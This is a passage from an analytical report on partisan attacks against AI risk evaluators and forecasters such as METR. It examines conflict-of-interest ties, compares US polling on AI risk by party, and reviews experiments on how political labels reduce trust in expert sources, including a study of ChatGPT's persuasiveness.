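Staff and family ties are also well documented, often by the organisations themselves. METR has stated that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving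 OpenAI and the company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR told her that he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials defended such overlaps to Curi on practical grounds, saying that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well placed to evaluate their models.

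Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, connects these circles to forecasting through Page Hedley, who runs an evaluation group called Guidelight and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Hedley was previously a policy adviser at OpenAI and a programme director at Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker associated with effective altruism.

Five days later, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examined the conflict-of-interest standard that METR and other evaluators had adopted. The standard covers only whether staff work for a company while they are evaluating it, whereas the journal PNAS counts interests from the previous 48 months. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic in November 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded "No" under simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman could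 cite the talks because METR, to its credit, had disclosed them elsewhere in the same assessment, but a busy official would read only the checklist.

Together, these criticisms make a serious case, and none of them depends on anyone having lied. Gyges compares METR with an accounting firm, which the law would bar from auditing a company run by former housemates or partners of the firm's staff, and adds that about 35 employees cannot watch over a business with thousands. Bak-Coleman applies the test in METR's own policy of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. He thinks the outsider would, and compares the arrangement to oil companies funding the charities that fund their inspectors.

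The critics have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, Musk competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the administration fears that a slowdown would help China and hurt a stock market that AI shares have lifted, as Forlini notes. No such stake is apparent from Bak-Coleman's writing, but he is hardly neutral about the risk itself, since he calls predictions that AI will destroy humanity "crank claims". Still, the documents support what the critics say about who funds whom.

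### Whether the results are biased

Ties of this kind are a reason to look for bias, but they do not establish it. Bak-Coleman's comparison with drug trials is apt up to a point, because medical journals adopted conflict-of-interest rules after industry money had distorted published results. In a drug trial, though, everyone knows which result the sponsor wants, while the critics here disagree about which result the ties favor. Gyges and Bak-Coleman fear that METR will go easy on Anthropic to keep its access, its friends or a job offer. Sacks and the Foundation for Freedom Online fear that the network exaggerates danger to win power over AI. Bass holds both views, on the theory that alarm advertises Anthropic's models and brings regulation that suits the company.

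A reassuring result can clear a source suspected only of alarmism, but not one also suspected of protecting the companies. Suppose the earlier legislator, who starts with a 5% belief that the risk is high, thinks there is a 25% chance that METR always reports "high" and a 25% chance that it always reports "low". A "low" report then cuts the legislator's belief that the risk is high to about 2.6%, compared with about 1% if alarmism were the only worry. It also raises, from 25% to 37%, the legislator's suspicion that METR is protecting the companies.

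The published work gives limited help in deciding between the two suspicions. METR's *Why donate?* summarises a randomised trial in which experienced software developers overestimated how much AI tools helped their productivity. A group that wanted to make AI look powerful, whether to sell it or to frighten people, would have had little reason to publish that. But it is one result, and a group could publish it and still favour one side on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which shares many of METR's funders, has published both low and high estimates of catastrophic risk.

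The evidence on leniency is harder to interpret. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes. They disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions, although it adjusted some wording in response to Anthropic's comments. That is reassuring about this review, but it cannot show how a veto affects reviews in general, because readers see only the reviews that a company has allowed to appear. METR said that it expected different terms in future.

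The critics have not presented direct evidence of bias, which might include METR measurements that other laboratories could not reproduce or forecasts that repeatedly missed in the same direction.

### Which side?

Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists described themselves as left-leaning. Republicans who suspect the movement leans left are therefore right about most of its members. The survey doesn't cover forecasters specifically, and many people who forecast AI risk have no connection with the movement.

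The field's early history is more politically mixed. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe a field with unusually uniform ways of thinking, and discuss other scholars' charge that it is a "near-monoculture". The culture they describe grew out of transhumanism, online debates about rationality, and utilitarian philosophy, none of which is a party programme. Peter Thiel, an investor better known for supporting Republicans, was the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on extinction from AI.

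The same ideas can look right-wing from Europe. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, argue that effective altruism and concern for the far future suit Silicon Valley and the political activity allied with it, "especially from the current US administration". *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* objects less to the forecasts' funding than to their purpose. Müller and Spielkamp write that a probability of extinction creates an "illusion of neutrality" because nearly everyone agrees that extinction is bad. Even a small chance, multiplied by an almost unlimited number of future lives, outweighs discrimination or workers' rights, which nobody can put into the same calculation.

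Müller and Spielkamp also accuse the field of false precision, arguing that a survey of AI researchers collects personal judgments, whereas the probability of a coin toss rests on repeated trials. Scoring forecasts against outcomes partly answers this objection, but the objection holds for an event like extinction, where such scoring is impossible. Their complaint about neutrality concerns which questions forecasters choose, so it would stand even if the forecasts were perfectly accurate. A forecasting group could answer it only by asking about present harms too.

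### What officials did

The White House did not adopt METR as a referee, but there is no sign that it banned METR. Curi reported on September 18 that the administration preferred to let the industry police itself, and that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. That objection is closer to Raji's 2023 complaint than to the charge of being left-wing in the Pentagon's slogan, and an evaluator could address it by changing its funding and hiring.

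Others proposed different referees. One former Trump adviser suggested the programmer John Carmack, and Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review one another's models. A White House official told Curi that the companies should agree on what they wanted, and that they were free to slow down their own models if they thought the situation was so dire. The official discounted the warnings, reasoning that people who believed them would already have acted.

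By mid-October the leading companies had signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and that Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. METR had kept its role as an evaluator despite five weeks of attacks. Anthropic may have added a large commercial firm to reassure officials who distrusted the nonprofits, but it did not give that as its reason.

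Trump's own tone had softened by November. Early that month he said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

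The public record shows who attacked whom, which ties exist, and that some officials doubted the evaluators' independence. It doesn't show that trust in forecasts fell in September and recovered in November. The claim that some officials privately lowered their estimates of AI risk because of the label is an inference, and so is the claim that the attacks failed. Members of Congress who called for regulation after Coxon resigned were reacting to a former insider and to a very large public response, and most belonged to the party that the label did not offend. Trump may likewise have been responding to voters, without having changed his mind about the people who produce the estimates. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

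## Surveys: what the public and lawmakers think of AI risk and of experts

A share of 63% almost certainly includes many Republicans, so the politicians who treated worry about AI as a Democratic cause in September 2026 were not describing how voters were divided. The measured gap between the parties depends heavily on what pollsters ask.

### Party gaps on AI risk

Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about AI in 2025. In June, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults and found that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans, counting independents with the party they lean toward, felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life (*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025). In October, Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society, and 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose one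 of the two highest answers on a five-point scale (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Small gaps between Democrats and Republicans had appeared by the summer of 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, among 1,320 adults interviewed in June and July, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years. With samples of that size, chance could explain a gap of less than about 7 points. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters in which 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. That poll included only about 339 Republicans, so chance could explain its gap too.

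Three polls followed the attacks on AI risk groups in September. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, just after President Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Asked to choose between safety and innovation, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety first. In an Economist/YouGov (2026) poll from September 18 to 21, which included 1,401 registered voters, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). A few days later, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults, and 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed that AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

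| Poll | Dates | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Eom and colleagues | October 2025 | AI highly risky for society | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | Effect on the US will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
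| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | More concerned than excited | 61% | 52% | 9 |
| *Trump and AI* | September 15–16, 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| YouGov | September 18–21, 2026 | Risks of AI very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Labow | September 24–28, 2026 | AI developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The parties were already divided on regulation before September 2026, though the 2025 rows and the last two, read alone, might suggest that they agreed until then and split afterward. The gap in the Annenberg answers was 24 points in February and March and 22 points in June and July, before the resignation that set off the September attacks. Even in the middle of the controversy, the gap in *Trump and AI* was only 7 points.

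The gap between the parties depends more on the type of question than on the date of the survey. Republicans and Democrats give similar answers about their own feelings and priorities, but their answers differ when a question involves what the government should do. The question about the pace of AI mixes the two, because someone who says AI is developing too fast is also disagreeing with a president who opposes slowing it down. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. They differed on whether it should give priority to limiting environmental harm and to competing with other countries, which the parties were arguing about long before AI.

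The Economist/YouGov gap is harder to explain this way, because the question was about risk and did not mention policy. The gap may come partly from counting only the strongest answer, since the choice of cut-off affects totals. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but only 38% were "very concerned". Yet a strict cut-off need not produce a party gap. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, the parties were 2 points apart on the two highest answers, and 1 point apart when the middle answer, "somewhat risky", was included. Some of the 24-point gap therefore probably reflects a real difference in how strongly Democrats and Republicans felt by September, though a single poll cannot show when that difference arose.

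Wording can also move answers almost as much as party does. The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters twice about banning data centers in their area, describing the ban in the same words and changing only the alternative. When the alternative was to allow data centers with no rules specific to AI, 57% chose the ban. When it was to allow them with safety standards, 38% did. That 19-point difference is nearly as large as the party gap in Labow's figures.

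The institute's highest figures deserve the most caution. It found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, and it called partisan differences on such matters negligible. But it asked people to agree or disagree with a statement that mentioned no drawbacks, and people tend to agree with statements like that. The respondents also came from online panels that anyone can join, whereas Pew and NORC recruit theirs by random sampling. The survey is more informative about which descriptions appealed to each party. Republicans were more favourable than Democrats to national-security testing of the most capable models (65% to 56%) and less favourable to government-led safety standards (61% to 67%), though in practice the same laboratory might do both kinds of work.

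Republican legislators can therefore cite a poll for either position, the 83% if they want to regulate AI and the 29% if they don't.

### Whether the gap has grown

Pew has asked repeatedly since 2021 whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI, and at first Republicans were the more worried party. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, when the Republican share was 59%. By 2025 the parties were level, because the Republican share had fallen by 9 points and the Democratic share had risen by another 5. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports that an earlier survey, published by Zhang and Dafoe in 2019, also found Democrats more supportive of developing AI.

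The parties agreed in 2025 because concern had been rising among Democrats and falling among Republicans, and the two levels had met. Tech Brew (2025) called this a rare consensus and listed other polls with similar results, but the trends since 2021 suggested that Democrats would become the more worried party next. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that when Pew put the same question to 3,488 adults in June 2026, the total who were more concerned than excited had barely moved, from 50% to 52%. The total can stay steady while the parties move in opposite directions, as happened between 2023 and 2025.

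The best repeated question on the most extreme risk comes from YouGov. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Conservatives went from 3 points more concerned than liberals to 17 points less, and nearly all of the change happened among liberals. These figures can't be combined with the party figures in the table because liberals and Democrats are overlapping but different groups.

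If the partisan label had persuaded conservatives that the danger was invented, their worry should have fallen, but it stayed where it was. The pattern is also what we would expect if liberals trusted the people giving the warnings and conservatives suspected them of bias. But other explanations fit equally well. Liberals may have become more worried, without reading any forecasts, because AI companies grew close to a president they dislike. The same president may have reassured conservatives. Polls record what people believe, but finding out whether the label caused the pattern takes an experiment that assigns labels at random.

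YouGov's two readings are also three years apart, so the gap may have opened well before September 2026. The Annenberg survey is a better baseline for measuring that month's effect because its researchers interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and June–July. Between the two rounds, Republicans moved, if anything, toward the critics of AI. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53% to 58%, which could be chance, and the share opposed to new data centers in their area rose from 39% to 54%, which is too large a change to be chance. Interviewing the same panel again would show whether September reversed this.

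Republican opinion on the president's handling of AI was still unsettled when the attacks began. *Trump and AI* found that 40% of Republicans approved, 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure, whereas none were unsure about his performance as president overall. Voters without a firm view on a subject are the most likely to take their position from a party cue, so many Republicans may not have made up their minds when the September polls were taken. Neither party has a clear lead on AI. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

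### Worry about AI is not the same as trust in forecasters

Even if the parties worried equally about AI, they might not believe the same experts. Eom and colleagues grouped people by how far they regard science as a legitimate source of knowledge and guidance. Of those with low regard for science, 53% thought AI highly risky for society, compared with 44% of those with moderate regard and 48% of those with high regard. Most public worry about AI evidently doesn't depend on accepting what researchers say.

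People also worry about different harms from those that catastrophe forecasters study. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents causing harm by themselves. Pew found in June 2026 that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years. The party gap on this subject is modest, with 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expecting AI to hurt their own careers and wages in an Axios Harris poll reported by the Washington Times (2026). A Republican who fears for his job may support strict rules on AI without having any opinion about a 5% chance of extinction.

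Nobody can convert these answers into probabilities. Someone could reasonably say they are very concerned whether they think the chance that AI will end humanity is 1% or 50%. Answers also depend on how the question describes the event. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI could "potentially threaten" human survival. In another YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. Most people who told Quinnipiac they were concerned might still find the Forecasting Research Institute's estimates too high or too low.

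Pollsters rarely ask about forecasters by name. Few voters would recognise Metaculus or the Forecasting Research Institute, so a question about them would mostly measure guesses. The nearest substitutes are questions about scientists, the heads of AI companies, and public bodies that give expert advice.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. These results suggest that the public would welcome safety evaluators from outside the industry. They also suggest that accusations of being too close to Anthropic could hurt an evaluator or forecaster more with the general public than accusations of being left-wing, because distrust of AI companies is much more widespread than distrust of the left.

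### Trust in scientists and agencies

Scientists have a much better reputation, though Democrats trust them more than Republicans do. Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (2024) reports that, in an October 2024 survey of 9,593 adults, 88% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's best interests. In April 2020, near the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the figures were 91% and 85%. The gap grew from 6 points to 22, mostly because Republicans lost confidence.

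The same survey found a wider partisan gap over whether scientists should take an active part in policy debates. About two-thirds of Democrats wanted them to, compared with about a third of Republicans. Forecasters of AI risk publish probabilities so that policymakers will use them, which is something most Republicans would rather scientists avoided. Presenting a forecast without a recommendation may therefore help, at least with people who object to advocacy more than to science.

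Conservatives' trust in science began to decline long before the pandemic. *Politicization of Science in the Public Sphere* (Gauchat, 2012) used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans since the 1970s how much confidence they have in the people running various institutions. In 1974, about 48% of conservatives had a great deal of confidence in the scientific community, a higher share than among liberals or moderates. By 2010 the share had fallen to about 35%, the lowest of the three groups, while confidence among liberals and moderates had stayed fairly stable. Gauchat concluded that the cause was political, because a general loss of faith in institutions would have affected all three groups.

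Gauchat found that trust in science fell most among the most educated conservatives. Members of Congress and their staff are nearly all graduates, so this result weakens the hope that they will see past a political label because they are better informed. It is consistent with Kahan's identity account, but also with a simpler explanation, that educated conservatives knew more about the policies scientists had come to support.

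The link between political orientation and trust in scientists varies by country. Cologna and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people and found moderately high trust overall, averaging about 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the United States and a number of other Western countries, people on the right trusted scientists less. Elsewhere there was often no connection, and in some countries people on the left trusted scientists less. Cologna and colleagues suggest that right-wing parties in some countries and left-wing parties in others may have encouraged their supporters to doubt scientists. If so, whether a field of expertise becomes partisan depends a good deal on what party leaders say about it, and experts control only part of the outcome.

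Each party's trust in an institution can also change when control of the institution changes. During the pandemic, Democrats trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, much more than Republicans did. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025 and took charge of the department that includes the CDC. In polls by KFF, a health research organisation, Democrats' trust in the agency as a source of information on vaccines then fell sharply. The gap between the parties narrowed, largely because of this fall, and the agency did not become more widely trusted overall.

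Democrats who lowered their trust in the CDC may have been responding to the changes in its leadership and advice. A rational reader should trust a source less after learning that someone with a known lean now directs it. Polls of this kind can't distinguish this reasoning from party loyalty, because both lead to the same answer.

In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. Republicans are usually more suspicious of federal regulators than Democrats are, so the most likely reason for their greater trust is that their own president was in office. An AI forecasting body inside the government might therefore gain credibility with one party and lose it with the other whenever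 the presidency changes parties.

### What lawmakers themselves think

Legislators are much harder to survey than voters. In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey on AI policy to 7,355 members of US state legislatures, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%. The respondents resembled state legislators in general, with slightly more Republicans, but they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, since they chose to answer a long questionnaire about it. The survey also took place a year before ChatGPT made AI familiar, so it is evidence of what lawmakers thought before their parties had given them positions to follow.

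Jacobson and colleagues combined these answers with case studies of AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. They found broad support from both parties, even for kinds of regulation that usually divide them. But they studied only bills that became law, and bills with support from both parties are more likely to pass, so their cases make agreement look somewhat more common than it was. They report that the agreement later weakened as lobbying became better organised and the proposals more demanding.

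Four things, in their account, can turn a new subject into a partisan one. They call these partisan triggers:

| Trigger | How it can divide the parties | How it bears on AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Competing definitions of the problem | A new danger may belong to no party, while an old grievance already does | Critics compared AI evaluators with researchers on disinformation, whom many conservatives already resented |
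| Choice of policy tools | Broad central regulation divides the parties more than narrow rules for one industry | Readers take a high probability of catastrophe as an argument for licensing or a pause |
| Who takes part | Academics whom both parties find credible can hold support together, while advocates linked to one party provoke opposition | Critics present forecasters as advocates, and forecasters present themselves as researchers |
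| Which policy area the subject joins | Some areas, such as criminal justice, already have fixed party positions | A forecast about biological weapons may reach defence committees, and one about discrimination may not |

Jacobson and colleagues did not study forecasters, so the last column applies their scheme to events they did not examine. It suggests that disputes over who forecasters are could matter more than disputes over their forecasts. Lawmakers in the early period deferred to experts they regarded as nonpartisan. If Republicans now group forecasters with the advocates, a legislator has a reason to stop deferring to them without checking any forecast.

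Forecasters could use what Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping", which means taking a new subject to whichever existing policy area is friendliest to it. Jacobson and colleagues cite research in which local officials of both parties supported using AI to plan for natural disasters, and other research in which state legislators divided along party lines over consumer protection. A forecaster could, for example, present the same probability as information for emergency planning rather than consumer protection. The Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll who preferred national-security testing to government safety standards would probably respond to this change in presentation. The strategy would not work for long if opponents could show that the same people were behind the forecast.

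Citations show how federal policymakers use science without depending on who answers a survey. In *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) examined which scientific papers congressional committees and politically aligned think tanks cited over about 25 years. Documents from committees under Democratic control were about 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control, and left-leaning think tanks were about five times as likely to do so as right-leaning ones. Only around one in twenty of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides. The gap persisted after the researchers accounted for the two parties' interest in different subjects.

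Furnas and colleagues also surveyed more than 3,000 people in and around policymaking, and found that Democrats trusted scientists and scientific institutions considerably more than Republicans did. They offer this as only a possible explanation for the citations, because a survey taken at the end of the period cannot establish what caused choices made over decades. Committees may also cite research to justify a decision they have already made. Citations measure how useful a source is in public argument, which is a large part of credibility for legislators, but they are weak evidence of which research changed anyone's mind.

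This record is the baseline for judging any damage to AI forecasting. If, over the next few years, Democratic committees cite AI forecasts 1.8 times as often as Republican committees do, that would be the ordinary ratio for scientific work of every kind, though reporters might take it as proof that the attacks of September 2026 had worked. The political label would have done forecasters extra harm only if the ratio were clearly higher than 1.8 or had risen after September.

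## Experiments: what happens to trust when an expert source is given a political label

Researchers can test whether a political label changes trust in a source by telling a randomly chosen half of a group that the source has taken a political side, then comparing how much the two halves trust it. Citation counts will take years to reveal such a change and cannot show that the label caused it. The most thorough experiment of this kind concerns *Nature*, a leading scientific journal, which endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election.

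### The *Nature* endorsement

Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 US adults online in the summer of 2021 for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. Half read a summary of *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden, in which the journal criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic and said it expected Biden to do better. The other half read about the journal's new visual design.

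Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those who did not. Their confidence that the journal was well informed was 0.85 standard deviations lower, enough to move someone from the middle of the sample to about the bottom fifth. Their confidence in its impartiality was 0.63 standard deviations lower. Among Biden supporters, confidence that *Nature* was well informed was only 0.11 standard deviations higher, and views of its impartiality did not measurably change. The endorsement did not improve opinions of Biden.

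Zhang also measured behavior by letting all participants request articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19, with *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic and news websites as the choices. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the new design asked for the *Nature* article, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, so people had good reason to want reliable information. This result most resembles the situation of a congressional aide deciding whose numbers to put in a briefing.

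Trump supporters' trust in US scientists in general fell much less, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, and even that estimate may be too high. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reproduced nearly all of Zhang's results and confirmed the loss of trust in the journal, but found weaker evidence that it spread to other scientists. If AI forecasting works similarly, attacks on METR would hurt METR far more than Metaculus. The damage could spread further if forecasting groups share donors, since *Nature* does not share its donors with the rest of science.

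It is harder to tell from this experiment whether *Nature* became less able to change people's minds. Zhang showed all participants a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Trump supporters who knew of the endorsement were about as likely to believe the statement as those who didn't. But because everyone saw the statement, the experiment can't show whether it changed any minds. Most Americans had also made up their minds about climate change long before 2021, whereas few have a settled view on the chance of an AI catastrophe, so on that question they have less to go on besides the source.

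Before the experiment, Zhang asked participants how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who thought it not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened. The Bayesian model predicts this, because readers who suspected a lean would already have discounted the journal. Kahan's identity account can also explain it, since the news that a journal has joined the other side should matter most to people who didn't know. Biden supporters fit the simple Bayesian model less well, because they did not come to doubt the journal's impartiality, whereas a reader worried only about bias should doubt a journal that endorses anyone, even the reader's own candidate.

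If the same pattern holds for AI, the September 2026 attacks could reduce trust most among people who had never thought of AI forecasters as political. People who had followed the dispute over Open Philanthropy's money since 2023 would have learned little from them. The effect would probably be no larger than the one found for *Nature*, because endorsing a presidential candidate is about as partisan as a journal can get, while the claim that AI forecasters are partisan rests on their donors, staff and friendships. Zhang also measured trust within minutes of a single message, so the loss may have faded later.

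### A label the source did not choose

*Nature* endorsed Biden, but an agency can acquire a political label without doing anything. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defended spraying citrus trees with antibiotics under both Trump and Biden, using the same scientific evidence. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, described the policy to 5,566 Democrats and varied which president they named. When they named Biden, 28.6% of respondents wanted spraying to remain legal, compared with 21.1% when they named Trump. Respondents also trusted the agency's scientific evaluation less under Trump, although the listed arguments were identical.

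The label also affected donations. Participants who read about Trump's EPA gave 39% of a one-dollar bonus to a nonpartisan group that opposes the spraying, compared with 34% for those who read about Biden's EPA. But the label didn't change how much they would pay for orange juice a few days later. Among people who often drank orange juice, donations were nearly the same under both labels, while those who rarely drank it gave about a quarter more when the EPA was described as Trump's. Familiarity may protect a source's credibility, which would help forecasters keep the trust of officials who already use their work.

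Burnitt and colleagues studied only Democrats, because they could not recruit enough Republicans. In Zhang's experiment the losses were among Trump supporters, so together the two show that people on both sides discount an expert body linked to the other. Burnitt's experiment doesn't favour either theoretical account, because a Democrat might reason that Trump's appointees could pressure the agency's scientists, or might simply dislike anything connected with Trump.

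### Advocacy, posts and protests

Milder political behaviour often does little harm to a scientist's credibility. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) invented a climate scientist called Dave Wilson, and in the summer of 2014 asked more than 1,200 American adults to read his biography and one of his Facebook posts. Some posts described research, and others argued for a policy. Wilson's credibility clearly fell only when he called for more nuclear power. One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation that the public showed at least some tolerance for advocacy. The nuclear result fits poorly with the theory that people give more credence to reports that go against a source's suspected leaning, since people don't expect a climate campaigner to promote nuclear power. Perhaps readers were judging the policy more than the scientist.

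Openly partisan posts do more damage. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, examined the Twitter accounts of about 98,000 US academics. Between 2016 and 2022, 44% of them took a side on at least one contested subject such as abortion or immigration, compared with 7% of US users outside universities. Alabrese and colleagues then built fictional profiles from real posts and asked 1,700 Americans to rate them. They repeated the exercise with 2,000 others and got the same main results. Respondents found neutral scientists the most credible:

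| Scientist's posts | Credibility compared with a neutral scientist | Respondents' willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Democratic | 11% lower | 11% lower |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Moderately Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Strongly Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |

These averages combine different responses from Democrats and Republicans. Democrats trusted neutral and Democratic scientists about equally and Republican ones less, while Republicans tended to prefer moderately Republican scientists. The average penalty therefore depends on the sample's mix of parties, and keeping the trust of both parties is harder for a forecaster than it looks from the table.

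Alabrese and colleagues also used profiles of economists to test the effect of a party signal separately from the effect of sharing politically sensitive research. Republicans found an economist less credible for sharing research that went against their views, and less credible still if the profile also carried a left-leaning signal. Forecasters who never mention a party may therefore lose some credibility just by publishing numbers on a subject the parties fight over. Both accounts predict this, because such a post can reveal a bias and also threaten a group's position.

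Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a larger penalty than the experiments had shown. Many hesitated to share political views at all, much like the honest advisers in Morris's model. If AI forecasters also overestimate the penalty, they could shade their published numbers to avoid a small loss.

Researchers disagree about how protesting affects scientists' credibility. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, gave 2,856 Americans accounts of climate protests and found that a scientist who took part was no less credible than one who only endorsed the protest. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, pointed out that both of those scientists had already taken a side, and compared activists with non-activist scientists. Among 491 Americans, a scientist who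 attended rallies seemed slightly less competent than one who gave public lectures (0.15 standard deviations), but readers agreed with the two about equally. Among 636 others, a scientist arrested for blocking trains seemed much less expert (0.63 standard deviations), and trust in the whole research field fell by 0.25. Each participant rated both kinds of scientist, which may have made the contrast sharper than in ordinary news.

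Thürmer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that is relevant to how forecasters present their results. Climate scientists gained credibility by writing opinion articles that gave information and suggested education campaigns. The gain disappeared when they recommended regulation.

### When the adviser is a machine

Forecasts, like a chatbot's advice, often reach readers from a source they know only by name. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how a political label affects such a source. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind while sticking to the truth.

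Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message. Another quarter read that AI systems can be biased in general. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The last group read the same warning along with facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from the party they opposed. Altman has given money to both parties, so DiGiuseppe and Robison could truthfully link him to whichever party a participant opposed.

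Without a warning, people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the warning that included Altman, it fell by 0.86, a 28% smaller effect. The shorter partisan warning reduced the effect by 23%. The share of people who abandoned the belief completely fell from 34% to 22%. The general warning made no measurable difference. This is encouraging for forecasters who publish their error rates, because admitting to being fallible seems to reduce persuasiveness much less than being linked to a party.

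Still, the label removed only a little over a quarter of the effect. In the earlier arithmetic for a forecast, a suspicion of only 5% would remove about as much of a "high" report's effect on belief. People who had just read that a chatbot favoured their opponents presumably suspected it more than that, so they must have been judging its arguments on their merits as well as considering its bias. A chatbot can explain why rent control reduces building, and the user can check the reasoning. A forecaster who publishes "10% by 2100" gives readers much less to check, so the same label would probably reduce the forecast's influence more.

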